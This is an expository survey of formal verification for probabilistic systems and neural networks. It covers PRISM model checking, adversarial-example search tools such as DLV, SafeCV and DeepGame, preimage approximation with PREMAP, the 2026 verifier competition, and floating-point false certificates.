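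Storm is the best-known alternative to PRISM. It offers a similar choice between explicit storage, decision diagrams and a mixture, but the two tools use the name "hybrid" differently. Storm's hybrid engine converts the model to an explicit form for heavy numerical work, whereas PRISM's keeps the matrix largely as a decision diagram. Storm's hybrid engine is closer to PRISM's sparse engine, which is faster than PRISM's hybrid engine but uses more memory. Storm's fully symbolic engine handles only discrete-time models, while PRISM's also accepts continuous-time Markov chains. Storm can read models in the PRISM language, so a user can run the same file through both tools and compare the answers.

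### Bluetooth discovery, state by state

A study of Bluetooth shows what an exhaustive calculation can find and how much work it can take. Before two Bluetooth devices can communicate, one has to discover the other. The searching device hops rapidly through 32 radio frequencies. The other listens on one frequency for 11.25 milliseconds, then sleeps for most of a 0.64-second cycle before listening again. After replying, it waits a random time to avoid transmitting at the same time as other devices.

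*A Formal Analysis of Bluetooth Device Discovery* (Duflot, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2006) models device discovery as a Markov chain, with modules that advance together at each clock tick. The devices' clocks can start in any relation to each other, which gives 17,179,869,184 possible starting states. The paper divides these into 32 groups, with a model for each. For a single reply, each model had about 3.4 billion states, but PRISM built it in under a minute and checked it in one or two seconds on a workstation with 1 gigabyte of memory. The models were regular enough for decision diagrams to compress them.

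The longest possible wait for one reply was 2.57 seconds, during which the listening device goes to sleep four times. This happens from 860,160 starting states, or about one in 20,000. For two replies, the worst expected wait was 5.18 seconds. It occurs from only 518 starting states, or about one in 33 million, so random simulation would probably have missed it. PRISM also lists the states responsible, which let the researchers trace how the two frequency sequences repeatedly fail to match.

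An analyst might reasonably treat the waits for the first and second reply as independent. This shortcut gave a probability of 0.455 that the listening device never goes back to sleep before its second reply, while the exact figure was 0.461. Unlike the worst-case times, both figures assume that all starting states are equally likely.

Much of the speed came from simplifications the researchers devised. For example, a sleeping device does nothing for 2,012 ticks, so they replaced those ticks with one long step. In one experiment, this and similar changes cut the model from 941 billion states to 3.4 billion, and the checking time from over 15 hours to 2 seconds. Even so, each model for two replies had about 56 billion states and took roughly 80 minutes to build and 165 minutes to check. The researchers obtained some results for up to five replies but could not finish an exhaustive analysis.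 They also modelled only one listening device, so the results do not cover collisions between replies.

PRISM has many other uses. In their survey of applications, Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that collected data from sensors. In a real trial, it did better with policies from probabilistic model checking than with existing hand-designed ones.

### State explosion and the missing model

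The trouble with further Bluetooth replies is an example of state explosion, in which the model grows exponentially as the system grows steadily. One robot in the opening example has 3 states, two have 9, and 17 have about 129 million, which is beyond the usual range of PRISM's default engine. If each robot also has a battery with 100 levels, five robots can have 2.4 trillion joint states. Decision diagrams help when the components are alike. Simulation avoids building the model, but it gives only a statistical guarantee and does not by itself find the best policy.

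PRISM also needs a finite model, which someone has to write. Kwiatkowska's 2025 talk in Amsterdam described tools such as PRISM and Storm as "limited to state-based models". A trained network is a list of weights, with no states or transition probabilities to copy into a model file. Listing its inputs is impractical, since even a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has about 10^1888 possible values, and the weights rarely have the regularity that decision diagrams exploit. A finite summary can sometimes replace the network, as in later work on games with neural perception and on text generators, but the proof then covers only the summary. To prove something about the network's decisions, a verifier has to work with the function that the weights define.

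## Searching for the smallest change that fools an image classifier

Huang and colleagues built the Oxford group's first tool for verifying image classifiers, DLV (Deep Learning Verification), for their 2016 paper. DLV verifies a classifier by searching a region that the user specifies. It tries chosen kinds of change to the image until the network gives a different answer or there are no changes left to try. The group's later tools also search, but in different places and with stronger guarantees about the result.

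### Exhaustive search, layer by layer

A region contains infinitely many points, so DLV moves through it in fixed-size steps and can miss an error between them. Huang and colleagues showed this with a small network that separates points above a curve from points below it. They checked the point (3.59, 1.11) and its eight neighbours on a grid with spacing 1. The network put all nine in the same class, although the class boundary ran through the region. DLV then moved to the network's first hidden layer, took finer steps there, and found a point in the other class.

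The guarantee therefore depends on the steps. A step is "minimal" if, when its two end points have the same class, every image that a smaller step could reach between them also has that class. With minimal steps, an exhaustive search finds an adversarial example whenever the region contains one. The researchers concede that computing such steps is impractical. Digital images have a natural smallest step of one grey level, but even if each pixel of a 28-by-28 image could only go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, the search would have to check 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, images.

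DLV takes several shortcuts to avoid this, and a "safe" verdict depends on all of them. It changes only the units whose values are furthest from their layer's average, and it divides them into groups that it treats as independent. Ten groups of ten units, with two settings per unit, have about 10³⁰ joint settings, but only 10,240 if DLV can check each group separately. It also allows small mismatches between the steps in one layer and those in the next, because exact matching made the steps too small for the search to finish.

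The shortcuts let DLV run on large networks with an ordinary laptop. One network had 600,810 parameters and was trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. DLV could fool it on most images by changing fewer than 100 of the 21,632 values in its first hidden layer, which took up to several minutes per image. On a network with 1.25 million parameters for small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 collection), DLV took between a few seconds and 20 minutes.

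The largest network was VGG16, which has 138 million parameters. DLV made it classify a street sign as a bird house by changing 6,346 values in the second layer. DLV reported another street sign safe, but it considered only 20,000 values, less than 1% of that layer, so other small changes to the image could still fool the network.

### A game over features and pixels

*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) introduced SafeCV, a tool that needs only the network's output for each image it submits and does not examine the network's layers. It chooses where to make changes using SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), a computer-vision method that involves no neural network. SIFT blurs an image by different amounts and looks for spots that are lighter or darker than their surroundings. These spots, called keypoints, each have a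 position, a size and a strength, and SafeCV concentrates on pixels near the strong ones.

The search is set up as a game between two players. One picks a keypoint, and the other picks a nearby pixel and makes it as bright or as dark as possible. They repeat this until the network's classification changes or the image is too far from the original. The reward is one divided by the distance from the original, so smaller changes score higher. In the experiments, the players cooperated rather than competed.

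SafeCV explores the game by Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of partly altered images, plays random moves from each new branch until the game ends, and passes the reward back up the tree. A branch's priority is its average reward plus √(2 ln n / m), where n is the number of visits to its parent and m is the number of visits to the branch. Suppose one keypoint has an average reward of 0.3 after ten visits and another has 0.2 after two. Their priorities are about 1.0 and 1.8, so the search tries the second keypoint next because it has been explored less.

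Wicker and colleagues tested a small network, about 90% accurate, that had won a public contest to recognise traffic lights in dashboard-camera images. On average, changing fewer than five of the 37,632 numbers in an image changed the network's answer, and the test took 0.3 seconds per image. In one case, as in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's traffic-light image, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green, with 90% confidence. The researchers then used SafeCV on the 500 images, out of 1,000, that the network did not already classify as green. It made the network classify all 500 as green, with an average of 3.23 changes.

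They also printed an altered photograph of Oxford traffic lights and photographed the print from several angles and distances. The object-recognition network YOLO still mistook the lights for ovens, microwaves or television screens. Other researchers had argued that adversarial examples hardly matter for vehicles because the examples stop working when the camera moves. This result is a counterexample, but a single printed picture can't show how common such cases are.

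SafeCV is good at finding failures, but running out of time without finding one does not prove that a network is safe. The researchers wrote that they "have not yet found a network that is safe".

### How a speed limit on the output gives a proof

The next step was to put numbers on safety as well as on failure. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, set out to calculate the maximum safe radius, the distance from an image x to the nearest image that a network f classifies differently:

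MSR(x) = min { ‖x − x′‖ : f(x′) ≠ f(x) }.

Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest change that fools the classifier. A lower bound is harder to establish because it requires showing that no image closer than some distance to the original fools it, including images nobody has tried.

A Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast a function can change as its input moves, makes such a claim possible. Suppose the highest-scoring class leads the runner-up by 2.0, and each class's score can change by at most 5 per unit of distance. The gap between any two scores can then change by at most 10 per unit. At distance r the lead is at least 2.0 − 10r, which is positive when r is below 0.2, so the maximum safe radius is at least 0.2. In general, it is at least the smallest gap divided by the sum of the two classes' Lipschitz constants.

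Every common type of layer has a Lipschitz constant, and a loose one is easy to compute, but it reduces the radius the tool can certify. If the only known bound on the gap's change were 100 per unit, the same calculation would certify a radius of just 0.02.

A grid of test images extends the proof beyond the first 0.2. Distance here is the largest change to any single input, and the grid points are 0.4 apart. If the network gives the right answer at every grid point with a lead of at least 2.0, it also gives the right answer for every image within 0.2 of a grid point. These neighbourhoods leave no gaps, so a finite set of tests covers the infinitely many images in the region. Three grid values per input (−0.4, 0 and 0.4 from the original) are enough to certify a radius of 0.6.

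With three grid values per input, a network with two inputs takes 9 tests and one with ten inputs takes 59,049. A 784-pixel digit takes 3⁷⁸⁴, which is too many to run. Wu and colleagues prove that the work grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The grid also has to be fine wherever the top class has only a small lead over the runner-up. At a decision boundary that lead is zero, so the method is better at showing that a region contains no adversarial examples than at locating the nearest one exactly.

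### Closing in from both sides

Since the full grid is too large to search exhaustively, Wu and colleagues built DeepGame, which improves both bounds for as long as the user lets it run. Much as in SafeCV, it uses Monte Carlo tree search for the upper bound, which drops each time the search finds a closer adversarial example.

DeepGame computes the lower bound with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. For each altered image, A* adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance still to go, and always extends the image with the smallest total. The estimate comes from the Lipschitz calculation. For example, an image at distance 0.3 whose lead has shrunk to 0.5 is at least 0.05 from a change of class, so its total is 0.35. Because the estimate is never too high, A* cannot skip a nearer adversarial example on the grid. Once it has examined every grid image up to some distance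 without finding one, that distance is a lower bound for the grid. The true radius can be smaller by at most half the diagonal of a grid cell.

The bounds remained far apart in practice. For an MNIST image of a 4, the upper bound fell to 2.84 in Euclidean distance, while the lower bound reached only 0.012, about the effect of changing one pixel by three grey levels out of 255. Each round of tree search took minutes, and each round of A* took from minutes to hours as the tree grew. With a fixed amount of computing, the gap widened as the researchers let more of the image vary.

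DeepGame was much more competitive at finding adversarial examples. The table gives averages for 1,000 images from each collection, with a limit of ten minutes per image. CW is a well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner. L0-TRE comes from another of the group's papers, *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), which measures distance by the number of changed pixels and averages the safe radius over a set of test images.

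| Tool | MNIST: pixels changed | MNIST: seconds | CIFAR-10: pixels changed | CIFAR-10: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLV | 13.0 | 181 | 3.5 | 158 |
| SafeCV | 28.0 | 12 | 9.2 | 26 |
| L0-TRE | 10.9 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| DeepGame | 6.1 | 4 | 2.9 | 5 |
| CW | 7.1 | 17 | 3.5 | 16 |

DeepGame therefore improved on both of its predecessors, but these figures carry no guarantee. For this comparison, the researchers inflated the A* estimate to find adversarial examples sooner, and so lost the lower bound.

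The game also has a competitive version, which measures how robust individual parts of an image, or features, are. One player picks the feature that is hardest to exploit, and the other looks for the smallest change within it that fools the network. For example, fooling the network on a photograph of a cat might take two altered pixels if they can be anywhere in the image. If they must all be in one feature, it might take three in the sky or the cat, four in the trees and five in the grass. The first player would then pick the grass, because it is the most robust feature.

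Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska used the Lipschitz constant differently in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), which introduced a tool called DeepGO. It chooses each test based on the previous ones instead of laying out a grid in advance. Suppose a single input varies from 0 to 1, the lead is 3 at 0 and 5 at 1, and the lead changes by at most 10 per unit of input. Lines falling at that rate from the two ends meet at 0.4, at a height of −1, so the lead might still become negative. If a test at 0.4 finds a lead of 2, the new lines meet no lower than 0.5, so the lead stays positive and three tests have proved that the answer never changes.

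The number of tests does not depend on the size of the network, so DeepGO can handle large networks. When several inputs vary, it nests one search inside another, and the number of tests multiplies with each added input, so it is better suited to checking a few pixels than a whole image.

The constant may also be set too low. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which uses the same kind of search, estimates it by multiplying the steepest slope seen so far by a safety factor. A narrow dip between two tests could be steeper than this estimate. The result is a proof only if the estimate is at least as large as the true constant, and a finite number of tests cannot establish this without further assumptions.

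Linear relaxation avoids the search by computing a lower bound from the network's weights. Wu and colleagues accepted that such methods give tight lower bounds, but pointed out that, unlike DeepGame, the ones they reviewed could not keep improving a bound with more time.

### From images to video

*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) extended DeepGame to networks that classify video clips. These networks process each frame with convolutional layers, then combine the frames with recurrent layers, which retain information from earlier frames.

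The main change is that Wu and Kwiatkowska measure how far two clips differ by comparing their optical flows instead of their pixels. The optical flow between two consecutive frames is the apparent motion of every pixel, such as three pixels to the right and one down, so a clip of 16 frames has 15 flows. In the game, one player picks a flow and the other alters the motions in it. The tool then applies the altered motions to the original frames and gives the resulting clip to the network. A* again supplies the lower bound, while a search along the network's gradients replaces tree search for the upper bound. Wu and Kwiatkowska demonstrated the method on UCF101, a collection of clips of human actions.

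A safe radius for motion covers clips in which things move slightly differently, but not a clip that is uniformly darker, because dimming every frame equally does not change the motion. The guarantee also has a gap, because the Lipschitz condition limits changes to the frames, while the grid is made of changes to the flow. The relation between the two depends on how the flow is extracted, and the paper does not establish it.

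### What counts as the same image

The main objection to all this work is that pixel distance doesn't match people's judgement of whether two images are the same. A handwritten 1 might be a vertical bar 20 pixels tall and 2 wide, white on black. Moving it one pixel sideways flips 40 pixels between black and white, a Euclidean distance of √40, or 6.3, but nobody would notice. Adding a thin line of eight white pixels at the top left changes the image by only √8, or 2.8, and turns the 1 into a 7. A certificate with radius 3 would therefore guarantee that the network gives the 7 the same label as the original 1, which is wrong, and would not cover the shifted 1, which should keep its label.

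The distance of 2.8 is about the same as DeepGame's upper bound for the 4, so an adversarial example at that distance may not be subtle.

Wicker and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that no distance captures perceived similarity perfectly, and that there is no principled reason to treat one of the usual distances as the right one. Counting changed pixels favours a few drastic changes, whereas a small ℓ∞ distance permits only faint ones. A sticker on a road sign fits neither description well, and later work on patch attacks treats it separately.

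The researchers had partial answers. DLV lets the user define changes such as scratches or a different camera angle. Wu and colleagues note that their theory works for any true distance metric and could be adapted to measures of image similarity. SIFT is closer to human perception, but it is used only to choose where to search, so a person still has to decide which images a certificate covers.

Another criticism is that a safe-or-unsafe verdict treats all mistakes alike. SafeCV made VGG16 label a great white shark as a tiger shark, a much less serious mistake than classifying a red light as green. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) argues that verification should distinguish marginally unsafe outputs from those that pose severe risks.

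### When robust classification can be learned at all

The 1 that becomes a 7 also raises a theoretical problem because it is unclear how a robust classifier should label it. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) distinguish two definitions of robustness that researchers had often confused. Let c be the true labelling, h the learned classifier, and x an input drawn at random. An adversary can change x to any z within distance ρ.

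- Under the "constant in the ball" definition, the classifier fails at x if h(z) ≠ c(x) for some z. It has to keep giving the original label.
- Under the "exact in the ball" definition, it fails at x if h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z. It has to give the correct label for the changed input.

The certificates described so far use the "constant" definition, which has the advantage of not requiring the true label of z. But a perfect classifier can fail to meet this definition. Suppose the task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the correct answer, so a classifier that is always right fails at every input. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the "exact" definition for this reason and use it in their results.

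They ask whether a computer can learn a robust classifier from a number of labelled examples that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. If the examples can come from any distribution, the answer is no for practically every kind of classifier, even when the adversary can flip only one bit.

For example, suppose every stop sign in the data is both red and eight-sided, and no other sign is either. The rules "stop means red" and "stop means eight-sided" both fit all the data, and more data of the same sort will never show which is right. If an adversary repaints one sign so that the two rules give different answers, any classifier must be wrong under one of them. If each rule is equally likely to be the true one, the learner's expected failure rate is at least one half, however much computing power it has.

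This result allows for worst-case data, so Gourdeau and colleagues also studied evenly distributed inputs and a very simple type of rule, the monotone conjunction, such as "bits 3, 8 and 20 are all 1". These rules are robustly learnable if the number of bits the adversary can flip grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. If it grows faster, no learner can learn them robustly from a polynomial number of examples.

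Two rules might each require 20 bits to be 1, with no bits in common. A random input satisfies a given rule about once in a million times, so both rules will almost certainly give "no" on all of 10,000 random examples, and the learner can't tell them apart. But about 59% of random inputs have at least 10 of a rule's 20 bits right, so an adversary who can flip 10 bits can often reach an input where one rule gives "yes" and the other gives "no".

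Computing time is a separate obstacle. Gourdeau and colleagues show that robust learning is hard whenever ordinary learning is hard. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) constructs tasks for which, under cryptographic assumptions, robust classifiers exist but all of them are slow.

These results limit how far anyone can rely on training to produce networks that would pass verification, but not what a verifier can prove about one decision of an existing network. They also point to a remedy, which is to give the learner more than random examples. A learner that can query the correct label of any input can identify a monotone conjunction exactly, and therefore robustly. In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022), Gourdeau, Kanade, Kwiatkowska and Worrell went on to study learners that can query only inputs near their training examples.

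## Bounding a network's outputs and mapping the inputs that lead to them

Linear relaxation bounds a network's outputs for a whole set of perturbed inputs at once, whereas search-based tools such as DeepGame test altered images one at a time. Several of the strongest current verifiers build on linear relaxation.

### From intervals to straight lines

Let y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x, with x between −1 and 1. Interval propagation, the crude range-tracking method from the opening section, puts ReLU(x) in [0, 1] and −0.5x in [−0.5, 0.5], so y must lie in [−0.5, 1.5]. These bounds are too loose because ReLU(x) reaches 1 only at x = 1, where −0.5x is −0.5.

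Linear relaxation keeps the dependence on x. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between the lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. Subtracting 0.5x throughout shows that y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x lies between 0 and 0.5, its exact range.

In general, suppose a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l), joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. The lower line can be αz for any α between 0 and 1. The choice of α affects the resulting bound; in the example, α = 0 and α = 1 both give a lower bound of −0.5 instead of 0. A unit whose input never changes sign needs no relaxation, because ReLU is already linear over its range.

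For a deep network, the method starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with its bounding lines, until it has a lower and an upper bound that are linear in the inputs. The lowest value of a linear function over a box is easy to find by setting each input to one end of its range. The bounds are exact here, but that is rare, and the slack tends to build up from layer to layer.

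### Splitting where the bounds are loose

For the small network in the opening section, linear relaxation gave an upper bound of 7 on z₁ + 3z₂, too loose to prove a limit of 6.5. Branch and bound tightens such bounds by splitting the problem and bounding each part separately.

Here a single split, on whether the unit z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is inactive or active, is enough to prove that the limit of 6.5 holds. If it is inactive, z₁ is 0, and the upper line for z₂ gives a bound of 1.5(x₁ − x₂) + 3, which is at most 6. If it is active, z₁ equals x₁ + x₂, and the bound becomes 2.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 3, which is also at most 6.

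A verifier repeats this, closing a branch once the bounds prove the requirement there and stopping altogether if it finds a counterexample. It can split on a unit, as above, or cut the range of one input in half. Splitting on units makes the method complete for ReLU networks, but the number of branches can double with each unit, so choosing splits well saves a lot of time.

### Working backwards from a decision

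Robustness verification checks whether every input in a region leads to the required output. Finding the set of inputs that do, called the preimage of the output, is more informative. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between Kwiatkowska's group and the University of Illinois, approximates the preimage from inside and from outside.

In the first example, the values of x between −1 and 1 that give y ≥ 0.25 are x ≤ −0.5 and x ≥ 0.5, which make up half of the interval. Wherever a lower bound on y is at least 0.25, y is too, so a lower bound yields an under-approximation, a set that contains only inputs with y ≥ 0.25. Setting α = 0.5 gives the best worst-case bound, but that bound is 0 everywhere, so the set is empty. With α = 1, the bound is 0.5x, and the set is the part from 0.5 to 1. Splitting the interval at x = 0 makes the function linear on each side and recovers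 both parts exactly.

An upper bound gives an over-approximation, a set that contains every input leading to the specified outputs but may also contain others. Before the split, the upper bound is 0.5 everywhere, so it excludes no inputs.

With several inputs, each linear bound defines a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a network that assigns a car's position on a square to one of four parking lots. Lot 1 wins if its score is at least as high as each of the other three, which gives three half-spaces. Their intersection is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. One of the first bounds is −4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98 ≥ 0. This is enough to prove that lot 1 scores at least as high as lot 2 at the point (0.5, 0.5), but not at (0.9, 0.5), which is also in lot 1.

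PREMAP refines this first polytope in a loop:

1. It picks the region where the polytope misses the most of the preimage by volume, which it estimates by running the network on random points.
2. It splits that region in two, on an input or on a unit.
3. It computes a new polytope for each half and adjusts the slopes α to make the polytope as large as possible, or as small as possible for an over-approximation.
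4. It stops when the polytopes cover a target volume or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

The polytopes never overlap, and their union is a valid approximation after every round, so the user can stop the program at any time. When splitting on inputs, PREMAP tries splitting on each one and keeps the split that helps most. This works well for a controller with eight inputs but takes too much computation for an image with 784 pixels. For images it splits on units instead, and picks the unit that divides the random points most evenly between active and inactive. It also uses each split to tighten the bounds on the rest of the network, through extra parameters called Lagrange multipliers.

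### How much a proved share is worth

An under-approximation contains only inputs that lead to the required output, so if it fills 90% of the input region, the network gives that output on at least 90% of the region. An over-approximation doesn't guarantee this, because it may also contain inputs that lead to other outputs.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the cart-pole task, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. They considered states in which the cart is right of centre and moving right, and the pole is tilted slightly right but swinging left. The controller should push left in these states. PREMAP took 12 seconds to find polytopes covering 90.0% of them. Checking a similar claim about a simulated moon lander took about seven minutes.

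The proof that this procedure is sound assumes exact volumes, but the algorithm estimates them from random points. Each state inside the polytopes has a proof, but the 90.0% figure is an estimate, and it equals the 90% target with no margin for error. For networks with few inputs, one could compute the volumes exactly, with more computation. The successor to PREMAP instead attaches confidence intervals to the estimates, which adds a statistical guarantee about the set's size to the proof for each of its members. With 2,000 samples, the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks.

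Volume can also mislead when a network has many inputs. Suppose a region around a 784-pixel image contains a box of adversarial examples half as wide as the region in every direction. The box fills 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the region, or about 10⁻²³⁶. An adversary might find it easily even though random noise would practically never land in it.

In one comparison in the PREMAP paper, the verifier α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds on a digit image with every pixel allowed to change by 0.04. PREMAP took three seconds to produce two polytopes covering 100% of the region, "up to sampling error". This result is informative about typical perturbations, but it doesn't certify robustness, because sampling could miss a gap in the coverage.

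### Results on controllers and digits

PREMAP improves most clearly on exact computation of the preimage. For the parking network, which has 20 hidden units, the exact method took 53 minutes on average and produced 13 polytopes. PREMAP covered 94.5% of the preimage with four polytopes in 1.1 seconds. For nine small networks that advise aircraft whether to climb or descend, the exact method took 106 minutes, while PREMAP took 11 seconds and covered 91% of the preimage.

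Coverage is the share of the preimage that the polytopes contain, not their share of the whole input region. If the preimage fills 80% of a region and the polytopes cover 75% of the preimage, the proof covers 60% of the region.

The exact method could not handle the larger controllers. On the cart-pole and moon lander controllers, which each have two layers of 64 units, PREMAP reached 75% coverage in at most 76 seconds. The controller that steers one aircraft into formation with another has two layers of 256 units, and PREMAP needed nearly ten minutes and 677 polytopes for the largest region tested.

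For images, Zhang and colleagues used a digit classifier with six layers of 100 units. When every pixel could change by up to 0.09, PREMAP covered 75% of the preimage in six minutes. Without the Lagrange multipliers it covered only 17%. Patches, in which a few pixels can take any value, were harder. A 3-by-3 patch in the centre of the image needed no splitting, but for a 4-by-4 patch PREMAP covered only 43% before it reached its limit on rounds.

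### Stickers on road signs

Patches matter in practice because graffiti, stickers and sunbeams can cover part of a road sign. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, extended the method to convolutional networks with a new version called PREMAP2. These networks are difficult to handle because they have so many units. Their network's first layer has 28,800 units, although the whole network has fewer weights than the fully connected network they compared it with.

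The most useful change in PREMAP2 was a better way to choose which unit to split. Choosing the unit that divides the random points most evenly does not account for how loose the relaxation is. For a unit with input between l and u, the gap between ReLU and its upper line at zero is −lu/(u − l). This gap is 0.5 for a unit ranging from −1 to 1, but only about 0.01 for one ranging from −0.01 to 1, so splitting the first unit removes a much larger gap. PREMAP2 combines four measures of this kind to choose the unit.

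It also skips slow calculations when the random points show that one side of a split contributes nothing, and it draws new points when a region has too few. Another change uses each split to tighten the bounds on earlier layers. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are at most 1 and a branch requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, both must be at least 0.5. This helped only slightly, because the extra computation offset much of the gain.

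The main test used 32-by-32-pixel photographs of German road signs, with randomly placed patches ranging from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels. The table shows how often each tool covered 90% of the preimage within ten minutes. ProbSpec is a competing tool that splits only on inputs, and the hard cases are those in which at least one tool had to split.

| Tool | Fully connected, all | Fully connected, hard | Convolutional, all | Convolutional, hard |
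|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 50% | 32% | 36% | 30% |
| PREMAP2 | 85% | 79% | 70% | 68% |
| ProbSpec | 29% | 4% | 13% | 5% |

PREMAP2 more than doubled the completion rate on the hard cases. Average time on the convolutional network fell from 392 to 204 seconds, including runs that reached the time limit. Patches near the centre of the image took longer than those near the edge, as expected with the sign in the middle. These results don't rule out a sticker that fools the network, because an attacker can choose a pattern from the part of the region that the polytopes leave out.

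The speed-ups on control tasks look larger, but Björklund and colleagues made both versions split on units, which suits these tasks badly. For the moon lander, PREMAP reached 49% coverage within the ten-minute limit, while PREMAP2 reached 75% in 30 seconds. On the formation-flying task, PREMAP2 reached only 47% in ten minutes, whereas the original PREMAP had reached 75% in about three minutes by splitting on inputs. The comparison therefore shows that PREMAP2 is better than PREMAP when both split on units, but it doesn't show that PREMAP2 is the best choice for a small controller.

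The approximations can also show which parts of an image a network is most sensitive to. Björklund and colleagues slid a 4-by-4 patch across a speed-limit sign and measured, at each position, what share of possible patches would leave the network's answer unchanged. The network was most sensitive near the digit 5, which distinguishes that sign from other speed-limit signs. Later work from Kwiatkowska's group uses preimages in planning, to summarise what a robot's vision network can output.

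### Random inputs with a known distribution

Sensor noise usually clusters around the true value, so the share of input volume that meets a requirement does not give the probability of meeting it. PREMAP2 allows for this by giving its random points different weights. Two other recent methods calculate bounds on the probability directly.

In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) apply branch and bound by splitting on units. Suppose that, after one split, the unit is active and the output is safe with probability between 0.55 and 0.60, and the unit is inactive and the output is safe with probability between 0.38 and 0.39. The total probability of a safe output is then between 0.93 and 0.99. The method next splits the first branch, which has the wider range. Wang and Tsiotras prove the method sound and complete for ReLU networks and report that it beats earlier methods when the network has a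 medium or large number of inputs. For non-Gaussian distributions, it may have to estimate the probabilities by sampling.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) split the input space into boxes. They sample points near the border between safe and unsafe inputs to decide where to cut, so that large boxes fall entirely on one side. They then use linear relaxation to prove boxes safe or unsafe. The probabilities of the safe boxes add up to a lower bound on the probability of safety, and subtracting those of the unsafe boxes from 1 gives an upper bound. The method is up to ten times faster than basic branch and bound and is not limited to ReLU, but it assumes Gaussian noise. Its benchmarks include the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs.

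### The 2026 competition

An annual competition compares verifiers on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools on 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. The table gives a selection.

| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 |
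| CORA (images) | Fully connected | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | Convolutional with shortcut connections | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| ViT (photographs) | Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGG16 (photographs) | Convolutional | 138 million | 150,000 |

These networks are much larger and more varied than the 300-unit aircraft networks of 2017, but size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. DLV could search only a small part of VGG16, which now has 18 problems with an average time limit of 20 minutes each.

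α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors, took first place. A tool's score on each benchmark is relative to the best tool's score, so a tool can have a high total without solving most of the problems.

Second place went to Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. If AI can write a competitive verifier this quickly, checking that verifiers are correct becomes more important. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one.

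Even in this competition, a tool can report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox, which came twelfth, does this when its sampling and optimisation find no violation, and its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV, which came fifth, includes one method that provides only probabilistic guarantees.

### Faulty verifiers and rounding errors

Rounding makes even counterexamples harder to check. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026 the input had to meet the limits exactly, and the organisers ran the network themselves in a fixed software environment. An output that violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earned points, but no longer counted as evidence against another tool's proof.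 Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases can still depend on how the machine does the arithmetic.

A false proof is harder to detect, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) therefore construct networks whose robustness follows from a short mathematical argument. One construction uses differences such as ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s), which are never negative because ReLU never decreases. But for s between −1 and 1, a relaxation that treats the two ReLUs separately gives a lower bound of −0.45 at best. Summing many such terms gives a problem that is hard for a verifier but has a known answer, so any reported counterexample must be wrong. Tests of five leading verifiers found several numerical tolerance problems and one programming error.

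A correct program can still issue a false certificate if it computes with exact numbers while the network runs on rounded ones, a gap that Katz and colleagues left open in 2017. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a formally verified certifier that computes without rounding and, like DeepGame, uses Lipschitz constants. For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less. A search of the test images found none at the distances normally used.

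The result changed when Murray tampered with the weights. The altered digit classifier adds a million to every unit in its last hidden layer and cancels the effect in the output layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.03 and subtracting it again gives 0. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found an image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The same change produced 204 false certificates for a clothing classifier and 370, or 7.9% of those issued, for a classifier of colour photographs. These are minimum counts, because the search can miss cases.

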